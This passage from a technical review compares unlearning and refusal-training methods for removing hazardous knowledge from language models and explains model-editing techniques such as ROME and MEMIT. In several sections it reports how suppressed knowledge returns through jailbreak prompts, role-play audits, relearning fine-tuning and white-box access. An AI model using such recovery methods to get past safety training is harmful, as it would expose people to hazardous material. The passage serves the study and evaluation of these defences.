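Results on other subjects suggest that the refusal baseline was imprecise. Łucki and colleagues trained one model to refuse biology questions and another to refuse cybersecurity questions. The biology model scored 33.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, almost the same as the cybersecurity model's 33.7%, while the original Zephyr scored 44.0%. On chemistry, which neither model had trained on, the biology model scored 28.6%, compared with Zephyr's 45.8%. This is possibly because technical questions from other fields resemble the hazardous biology questions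 in its training data more than the harmless ones. NPO's biology model showed the same effect more weakly, scoring 36.9% on cybersecurity and 37.0% on chemistry. The published RMU model had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity and lost one MMLU point, so the comparison of general ability understates its lead over models that had each unlearned a single subject.

This kind of spillover lowers the WMDP average, so readers of a paper that reports only that average could mistake it for thorough forgetting. In a product, it would worsen answers in fields the operator never meant to restrict.

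The row for intermediate layers comes from the logit lens, which treats a hidden state partway through the network as if it were the final one and reads off the scores of the four answer letters. After refusal training, the best layer still gave the correct answer to 48.2% of the questions, keeping more than half of the original model's advantage over guessing. After RMU, it gave the correct answer to 31.8%. Picking the best of many layers inflates all these figures a little. The refusal-trained model evidently still computes many correct answers and discards them in its last layers, which is consistent with suppression. RMU disturbs the hidden states early in the network, so later layers receive less usable information. Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy for all three methods using white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations.

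Their result makes the original reading of WMDP hard to defend. If a score near 25% means that the knowledge is gone, then refusal training removes it, a conclusion that Li and colleagues would reject and that evidence from the intermediate layers contradicts. Otherwise, the score can't establish removal for any method, and the case for RMU has to depend on its smaller side effects and on separate tests of what remains in the weights.

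### When DPO itself counts as unlearning

Zhang, Yang and colleagues class DPO with a small $\beta$ as an unlearning method because it makes harmful answers much less probable, whereas the comparison so far treats DPO as the opposite of unlearning. Their tests used open-ended harmful requests instead of WMDP questions.

Their stronger evidence comes from 100 requests that were not in the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the success rate of ten human-written jailbreak prompts, the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen requests, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused, and MMLU accuracy. Circuit Breaker trains the hidden states of harmful answers to point in a direction unrelated to their original one. Safe Unlearning is the researchers' own NPO-style method.

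| Method | Jailbreak success (%) | Perplexity of harmful answers | Harmless questions refused (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.8 | 1.71 | 4.0 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 54.3 | 1.74 | 4.4 | 67.7 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 68.0 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2 | 855,000 | 35.6 | 67.6 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 33,700 | 11.6 | 66.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9 | 1,760,000 | 5.2 | 68.1 |
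| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 589,000 | 29.6 | 67.4 |

DPO with a small $\beta$ defended against these prompts as well as RMU did, while plain fine-tuning on refusals did little. "Refusal training" therefore covers methods with very different effects, and a comparison that includes only the fine-tuning version uses a weak baseline. The two DPO rows differ only in $\beta$, so even a comparison that includes DPO may understate its effect if $\beta$ is poorly chosen.

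MMLU hardly changed here, whereas it fell 8.4 points in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. Requests for help with a crime are easier to tell apart from exam questions than one kind of biology question is from another, and this training included no exam questions whose correct answers DPO had to make less likely. However, DPO with a small $\beta$ refused three times as many harmless questions as RMU, and on Mistral-7B the difference was wider, at 24.4% against 2.0%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that adding harmless questions to the training data can greatly reduce these refusals. Łucki and colleagues' MMLU figures couldn't have revealed such refusals if the model still ranked the answer letters in the same order.

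DPO may not remove any knowledge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe a "ripple effect", in which a model trained to forget how to commit theft also seems to forget how to build a bomb. They attribute this to similarities among harmful answers, which form a distinct cluster in the model's hidden states and share steps and agreeable opening phrases. If they are right, training makes that whole type of answer unlikely. Text about theft seems unlikely to erase facts about explosives, so the effect looks more like general suppression of harmful replies. RMU and Safe Unlearning show the same effect, which raises the same doubt about them. The study also defines harmful knowledge very broadly, including a racist joke as well as instructions for a bomb, so the definition fits behavior better than facts.

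The ripple effect may not be dependable either. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning a list of harmful examples cut the success rate of those same requests to nearly zero but didn't generalize well enough to jailbreaks. In the same experiments, DPO refusal training typically reduced attack success to 5–10%. The paper's own method makes the model forget everything outside a chosen domain, so it is a strict comparison for a baseline that is supposed to keep the model's general abilities.

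### Newer comparisons are few

Few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test a refusal baseline on WMDP. The most thorough is *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, in which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran twelve methods on the biology questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of the methods train toward refusals: DPO, IDK fine-tuning with the answer preservation that worked well on TOFU, and ELM, which trains the model to imitate the answers it gives when prompted to act as a novice in bioweapons. For the refusal-based methods, they followed Łucki and colleagues in using GPT-4o to turn the documents into questions and answers.

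The refusal methods lowered multiple-choice accuracy less than the other methods did. This conflicts with the finding by Łucki and colleagues that DPO did about as well as RMU and NPO. Different amounts of training may partly explain the conflict. Fan, Wang and colleagues ran each method for 125 steps with four examples per step, whereas Łucki and colleagues made two passes through a mixture drawing on about 10,000 hazardous questions. The different base model could also matter.

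Fan, Wang and colleagues also removed the answer options and had the models answer in their own words, after showing them two examples of the expected format. A natural language inference model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer, and GPT-4o mini repeated the judgment as a check. The table gives the fraction of replies that contained the correct answer, so a lower number means more forgetting.

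| Method | Inference model | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.31 |

In this format a refusal does count as forgetting, because it doesn't contain the answer. DPO still gave the right answer to about a quarter of the questions, so it had failed to make the model refuse consistently. IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation did far better. (Fan, Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that DPO was the best of the refusal methods on this measure, which their scores contradict.)

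NPO's nearly perfect free-answer score partly reflects broken text, because gibberish also counts as forgetting. Asked about a risk in working with RNA viruses, the NPO and RMU models chose the same wrong letter, so multiple-choice scoring can't tell them apart. Without the options, the NPO model repeated one meaningless string and the RMU model produced an ungrammatical sentence. NPO had also pushed the logits for all four letters down to similarly low values, while RMU had kept a pattern closer to the original model's but changed the order.

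Fan, Wang and colleagues checked what each method had preserved by testing instruction following and grade-school mathematics, where a model has to write a usable reply. DPO stayed close to the original model on both, while NPO and related methods did much worse. DPO had no clear advantage over those methods on MMLU, so testing only on MMLU would have missed its main strength. The MMLU loss in the 2024 comparison may likewise exaggerate how much refusal training harms ordinary use. However, neither added test is close to biology, so they can't show whether the DPO model refuses harmless questions about viruses.

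RMU had the best average rank for forgetting and general ability across both formats, and DPO had the best among the refusal methods. When Fan, Wang and colleagues varied the settings, RMU also produced more forgetting than DPO wherever general ability remained reasonable. Łucki and colleagues also found RMU better than refusal training, though the two studies differ on how far refusal training lowers the WMDP score.

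IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation came last in the combined ranking, although it had succeeded on TOFU. Fan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which directly maximizes the probability of a refusal, while DPO only requires the refusal to become more likely relative to the real answer. In support, they found that a short period of DPO before IDK fine-tuning preserved more general ability without undoing the forgetting. The retain data may also have contributed, since it was general Wikipedia text, while TOFU's retain questions resemble the forgotten ones.

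Llama-3-8B-Instruct dates from 2024, so even this comparison is weak evidence about current models. Other papers omit the refusal baseline when they test hazardous knowledge. *OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025) includes DPO toward "I don't know" in its TOFU experiments, but on WMDP it compares its method only with RMU, NPO, SimNPO and a retrained reference. Its WMDP table also reports one minus accuracy, with higher scores counted as better, which would rank a model that avoids the right answers above one that guesses.

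*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gives a reason for the omission. It says DPO and IDK fine-tuning do not apply to WMDP because they need dialogue and the benchmark supplies plain documents. This obstacle is real but small, since Łucki and colleagues overcame it by using GPT-4o mini to generate ten questions per article, which took only about a thousand requests for each collection of documents.

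## How can removed knowledge be told from suppressed knowledge?

When refusal training ties RMU on WMDP, the claim that RMU removes knowledge while refusal training only suppresses it needs evidence about the weights.

### Identical outputs from different weights

Even if a model's outputs perfectly matched those of a model retrained without the target data, that would not show that the knowledge had been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

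A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. It differed from the bilingual model only in its starting weights, so the bilingual model must have learned faster because of something left in its weights. The same happened when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. Even a perfect forget quality score on TOFU would therefore not show that knowledge had been removed.

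Lee and colleagues also applied gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU to the original models, then trained new networks on the unlearned models' outputs. The new networks learned the targeted material more slowly than the unlearned models relearned it, which suggests that all three specialized methods had left some of the knowledge in the models.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

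Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Suppose that the World Health Organization might have been founded in either 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true year, treated as random, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who inspected the weights would be no better at guessing the year. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

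No one can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers estimate it by training. The usual relearning test trains an unlearned model on the forgotten facts and counts the steps until it can produce them again. Researchers can't tell from the step count alone whether the model recovered the facts or learned them again.

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by splitting the forgotten facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Learning when Pac-Man came out, for example, gives no information about when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If a model trained on the Pac-Man date now gives 1975 for the king, that year was already in its weights. Training on $T$ can improve the model's answers on $V$ because unlearning suppressed both groups together, so reversing the suppression for one tends to reverse it for the other.

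The researchers used four datasets. Years lists major twentieth-century events and their dates. For MMLU, they sorted the questions into ten subject groups with little overlap. WMDP-Deduped keeps the 785 of about 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions that remained after near-duplicates and skill-based questions were strictly filtered out. Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

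On Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared gradient difference and RMU with a simple baseline, which fine-tunes the model on a sentence for each incorrect option, such as one saying the king took the throne in 1971. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. After unlearning, each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used four-option questions.

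Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the facts to be forgotten more than training on wrong answers did. After retraining on $T$, however, every unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ recovered to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining, on all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. The specialized methods therefore did not clearly remove more knowledge than training on wrong answers did.

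The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is still 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. The forgotten dates largely came back even when RMU was applied strongly enough to push accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep down to 25%.

The results differed for the birthdays, where recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of at least 25%, so the models had recovered little after those two methods. On this dataset, the simple baseline did better than RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that further training easily reverses. If so, TOFU makes unlearning look more thorough than it would be on pretrained knowledge, because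 models also learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning. However, this is only one dataset, and the birthdays were recovered in an earlier version that accidentally gave some names more than one birthday.

To check that the test could detect suppression, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to still have the knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on $T$ raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

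A low recovery rate is weaker evidence of removal than a high one is of suppression. A method might suppress each fact in a different part of the network, so that restoring one has no effect on the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger did not include refusal training, although Łucki and colleagues had used other methods to recover much of the accuracy lost to it.

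### Models that never had the knowledge

A model that never knew either group of facts should gain nothing on $V$ from training on $T$. Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays. Its accuracy on $V$ reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and some of that small excess probably comes from reporting the best of several settings.

No such control exists for the other datasets, because Llama's pretraining data already included those facts. Some of the recovered accuracy on those datasets could come from better test-taking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. That strategy wouldn't work on the Years questions, where every option is a year, but accuracy recovered on them too.

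Relearning speed needs the same kind of control, because the advantage from earlier learning can be too small to recognize without one. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned German and then switched to another language. These models relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models never exposed to it, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models whose lost language was English, so the advantage didn't come only from having learned some earlier language.

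O'Brien and colleagues built the control for hazardous biology by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. Their stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents, removing any that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from the hazardous papers that accompany WMDP. They trained other models on unfiltered or more loosely filtered data.

To limit shortcuts, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens) of further training on biology papers.

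Training on ordinary Wikipedia text is a cleaner test because the text teaches the model little about the forgotten subject. This training left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid Circuit Breaking, which redirects hidden states on harmful text. The knowledge that returned must therefore have survived in the weights.

The filtered models also show that a model can use information in its prompt about a subject it hasn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with Circuit Breaking did poorly even then. A model that lacked only the facts could have found the answers in the abstract, so Circuit Breaking must also impair the model's ability to work with the subject. An operator might want that effect, but it is different from removing knowledge.

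O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect information and added the rewritten papers to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over just filtering out the originals, and fine-tuning on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

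### Auditing a refusal baseline

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested IDK fine-tuning, which they call rejection tuning. Their main benchmark, RWKU, tests what models learned about famous people in pretraining. They questioned each unlearned model directly and then under several audits that leave its weights unchanged, such as role-play instructions, example questions with answers, and small disturbances to the hidden states.

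The table gives ROUGE scores for Llama-3-8B after it had unlearned 30 people. The right-hand column takes the most successful audit for each method.

| Method | Direct question | Highest score under audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.794 | not audited |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.456 | 0.805 |
| DPO toward invented answers | 0.588 | 0.673 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.869 | 0.941 |

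After IDK fine-tuning, a role-play instruction alone restored the score to the untouched model's level, which is clear evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. DPO toward invented answers lost less of its effect under audit, but it had also caused less forgetting to begin with. NPO never lowered the score, so its results can't show whether it removes anything. On Phi-3, a smaller model, no method scored below the untouched model, so there was no forgetting for an audit to reverse, although Chen and colleagues describe Phi-3 as more resilient to auditing.

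On TOFU, the refusal baseline held up under the audits about as well as NPO. With 5% of the authors forgotten, the audits raised its score from 0.212 to at most 0.317 and NPO's from 0.264 to 0.304, compared with 0.732 before unlearning. Chen and colleagues attribute the better results on TOFU to unlearning on the same data the model had learned the facts from. But in Yuan and colleagues' TOFU experiments, the true answers stayed highly probable after IDK fine-tuning, so an audit can miss knowledge that is still there. The samples were also small, with 80 questions for this forget set.

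### Why suppression comes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for why plain fine-tuning is so easy to reverse. They trained small models on an artificial grammar with several equivalent forms for each symbol, then continued training on sequences that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped producing the excluded forms, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret them in a sequence and use them to predict what came next.

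Luo and colleagues attribute suppression and the loss of internal representations to different kinds of weight change. While the model is adapting its output, successive updates push the weights in a consistent direction, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ they have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Later updates are mostly random noise from the choice of examples, which partly cancels out, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take three times as long and the loss of internal representations nine times as long. Runs at three learning rates matched this prediction.

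A model trained on English and French, then on English alone, behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but for a while it could relearn French almost immediately. Relearning became much harder only after its internal representations of French had deteriorated. Luo and colleagues' result suggests that briefly training a model to refuse would only suppress its knowledge, though they didn't train models to refuse. Much longer training might destroy the knowledge, but the same random drift would presumably damage other knowledge missing from the training data.

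### How many training steps different methods withstand

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much further training unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs, at two of the learning rates they tried. TAR is designed to resist such training, and ELM imitates a novice's answers.

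| Model | Starting accuracy (%) | Steps, lower rate | Steps, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Llama | 48.2 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 40 | 46 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 40 | 30 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 | 66 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 40.8 | over 510 | 126 |

The RMU model started 22 points below the untouched model but needed only about ten more steps to reach 60%, so it regained most of its lost accuracy almost at once. The filtered model started at 41%, much closer to 60%, and still took far longer. However, it is also a different and weaker model than Llama, and a fair comparison would use its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model had never seen most of the material, yet it started well above the unlearned models. A score near 25% on the full set of questions may therefore be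 lower than ignorance alone would produce.

The 126 steps seem to conflict with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two groups used different training settings, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that models could guess from the answer options, so such guessing may account for part of the gap. Step counts also depend on the relearning text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored it much faster than text structured like the test questions.

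Needing many training steps to relearn knowledge doesn't prove that it was removed either. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, rescales parts of the weights and adds layers that compensate, so the model's answers stay practically the same. With strong enough rescaling, ordinary further training broke the model within about ten steps, before it could relearn anything. SpecDef had removed no knowledge, and they prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo its protection.

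## How do locate-then-edit methods differ from constrained fine-tuning?

Most of the unlearning methods described so far rely on gradient descent to find the weights that store the unwanted knowledge. A locate-then-edit method starts from a claim about where the network stores a fact, then calculates a change to the weights there. Constrained fine-tuning doesn't need such a claim, but researchers often copy their choice of layer from locate-then-edit methods.

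### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which locates a fact, and ROME, which edits it. Each layer of a language model adds the outputs of an attention module and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to a token's hidden state. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP processes the token's own state.

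Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it takes three kinds of run:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. They add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
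3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there. They do this for every token and layer in turn.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct answer in the normal run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the noisy run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability when the researchers restore state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

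$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o).$$

In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

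Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. Individual facts don't always fit this pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive word was "Windows" rather than the last word, "Player". The traces also locate layers only roughly, because researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of five or ten adjacent layers at once.

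### ROME writes one fact into one matrix

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's state into a vector $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into the output $Wk$. ROME (rank-one model editing) treats $W$ as a memory in which each key $k$ retrieves a value. The key represents a subject, and the value represents the information the model stores about it.

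To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ for the subject, averaged over texts in which random words precede the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The loss has a second term that keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still knows what kind of thing it is. Finally, ROME writes the pair into $W$ by solving

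$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*,$$

where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in the memory. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the other keys (without subtracting their mean), which Meng and colleagues estimate from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia text. The vector $\Lambda$ is the gap between the desired and current outputs, divided by a scalar. The update is therefore a column vector times a row vector, which has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer.

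Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Suppose keys have two entries, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. Other text then uses the first entry much more than the second. A key of $(1, 0)$ receives 1% of the change, while a key of $(0, 1)$ receives 99%. Without $C$, each would receive half. ROME therefore puts the edit mostly in directions that other text rarely uses.

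### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with one another. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 facts but had begun to degrade at 32. Their own method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. It drops the requirement that each new key retrieve exactly its new value and instead minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ the gaps between desired and current outputs, the change to $W$ is

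$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

The setting $\lambda$, typically 15,000, determines how much weight old facts get relative to new ones. With a single new key $k$, the update closes a fraction $a/(1+a)$ of the gap, where $a = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$. This fraction is always less than one, whereas ROME closes the whole gap. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues think this is probably why ROME's edits carry over better to rewordings when there are only a few edits.

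MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes tend to be more robust. Its developers used causal traces of GPT-J to choose layers 3 to 8. MEMIT computes the hidden state that layer 8 should have after the edit, then edits the layers in order to close the gap between the current state and this target. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest, so each contributes about a sixth. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after editing each layer because a change in one alters the input to the next.

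Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, object that MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones and that the damage accumulates over successive edits. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys of facts to preserve. It follows that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the layer gives the same output as before for every preserved key. To construct $P$, Fang and colleagues find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keep those with eigenvalues close to zero as the columns of $\hat U$, and set $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. The kept eigenvectors are directions that the preserved keys hardly use. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits and $I$ for the identity matrix, the final update is

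$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P\,(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

The guarantee is approximate in practice. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero. They also estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which can't cover everything the model knows. The projection also doesn't protect the edit from later training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights in the same unused directions.

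### The fine-tuning baselines

The fine-tuning baselines are similar to ROME. In their 2022 comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrix $W$ of one layer, minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the new answer $y$. ROME's search for $v_*$ also lowers this quantity. But in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning can change all of the roughly 10 million entries in $W$, while ROME trains only the 1,600 numbers in $v_*$ and then calculates the change to $W$.

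The gradients show another difference. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output at token $t$, the gradient for $W$ is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t g_t k_t^\top.$$

Each term has rank one, like ROME's update, but it uses the plain key $k_t$ without the correction by $C^{-1}$. The sum also includes words such as "is in downtown", which occur in prompts about other buildings. This gives fine-tuning two ways to disturb neighboring facts that ROME was designed to avoid. (The usual optimizer, Adam, rescales every entry, so the actual steps differ somewhat from this sum.)

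FT-L limits the damage by capping the change to each weight. After every step, it moves any weight that has gone too far back to the limit, so that

$$\|W' - W\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the left side is the largest change to any single weight. Meng and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and a tenth of that for GPT-J. The cap treats all weights alike, whether or not other facts depend on them. Other researchers proposed the idea in 2020, but *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they published no code and follows Meng and colleagues' version instead. That baseline thus comes from the developers of the method it competes with.

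FT-W replaces the cap with weight decay, a standard way to stop weights from growing large in training. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the best amount of decay depended heavily on the number of edits, but they tuned it only for 10,000 edits. Their results for fewer edits may therefore understate how well FT-W can perform.

FT-M changes the loss. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes FT-L as training all the answer's tokens from the prediction at a single position, whereas FT-M uses ordinary fine-tuning on the answer, with the prompt masked so that it contributes nothing to the loss. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the two losses are in effect

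$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT-L}} = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j|x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT-M}} = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j|x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

FT-L and FT-M are identical when the answer is one token. For "Keir Starmer", assuming one token per name, FT-L trains the model to predict both "Keir" and "Starmer" immediately after the prompt. The two probabilities can't sum to more than one, so the loss is lowest, at 1.39, when each is 0.5. FT-M trains the model to predict "Keir" first and "Starmer" after it, so its loss can approach zero.

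In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), FT-L trains the layer that ROME identified. FT-W differs from FT-L mainly in the loss. The table compares these choices with the original ones.

| Method | Limit on the change | Layer | Who chose the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rank-one update | 18 in GPT-2 XL | Its developers, from causal tracing |
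| Plain fine-tuning of one layer | Early stopping | 1 in GPT-2 XL, 21 in GPT-J | ROME's developers, by trying each layer |
| FT-L, original version | Cap on each weight | 0 in both models | ROME's developers, by trying each layer |
| FT-L, as Jiang and colleagues describe it | Cap on each weight | ROME's layer | Taken over from ROME |
| FT-W, as Jiang and colleagues describe it | Weight decay | Same as FT-L | Taken over from ROME |
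| FT-M | None beyond the single layer | Same as FT-L | Taken over from causal tracing |

Jiang and colleagues use ROME's layer because, they say, such settings have performed best. That conflicts with the original experiment, which used only 50 facts, where the best layers for fine-tuning GPT-2 XL were at the very bottom of the network, 17 or 18 layers below ROME's layer 18. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) instead tries every layer and keeps the best one. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) suggests that poor settings may explain earlier failures of fine-tuning.

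ROME's users often skip the locating step as well. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits at the default layer in EasyEdit, a common software library for model editing, so it needs no causal tracing to choose one. Method names are also used inconsistently. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024), FT-L means training an extra layer on top of a frozen model, which is a different technique from constrained fine-tuning.

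Constrained fine-tuning and locate-then-edit methods take similar computing time for single edits. On Llama-3-8B, Jiang and colleagues measured 4.35 seconds per edit for capped fine-tuning, 5.54 for MEMIT and 5.73 for ROME. For 10,000 edits on GPT-J, however, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues needed about 29 minutes with fine-tuning and 7.4 hours with MEMIT, although they had not yet parallelized MEMIT's slowest step.

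### How ZsRE and CounterFact score an edit

Both benchmarks measure edit success, generalization and locality, but they define them differently.

On ZsRE, edit success is the share of edited prompts for which the new answer is the model's most probable one. Generalization is the same share for rewordings of those prompts. Locality is accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts. GPT-2 XL answers 24.2% of these correctly before any edit, so a score of 24% can mean perfect locality. Jiang and colleagues define locality as the share of answers that stay unchanged, but an unedited model would then score 100%, and theirs scores about 32%. Meng and colleagues found locality accuracy insensitive to damage, because an edit is most likely to affect subjects similar to the edited one, and random facts rarely involve such subjects.

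They built CounterFact partly to fix this. Let $o^*$ be the new, false answer ("Paris") and $o^c$ the true one ("Seattle"). The three scores are the shares of prompts that satisfy

- $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the edited prompt, for edit success;
- $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on two rewordings, for generalization;
- $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$ on ten prompts about similar subjects with the same true answer, such as other Seattle landmarks, for locality.

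This test of success is more lenient than ZsRE's. If the edited model gives Paris a probability of 2% and Seattle 1%, the edit counts as successful, even though the model will almost always output something else.

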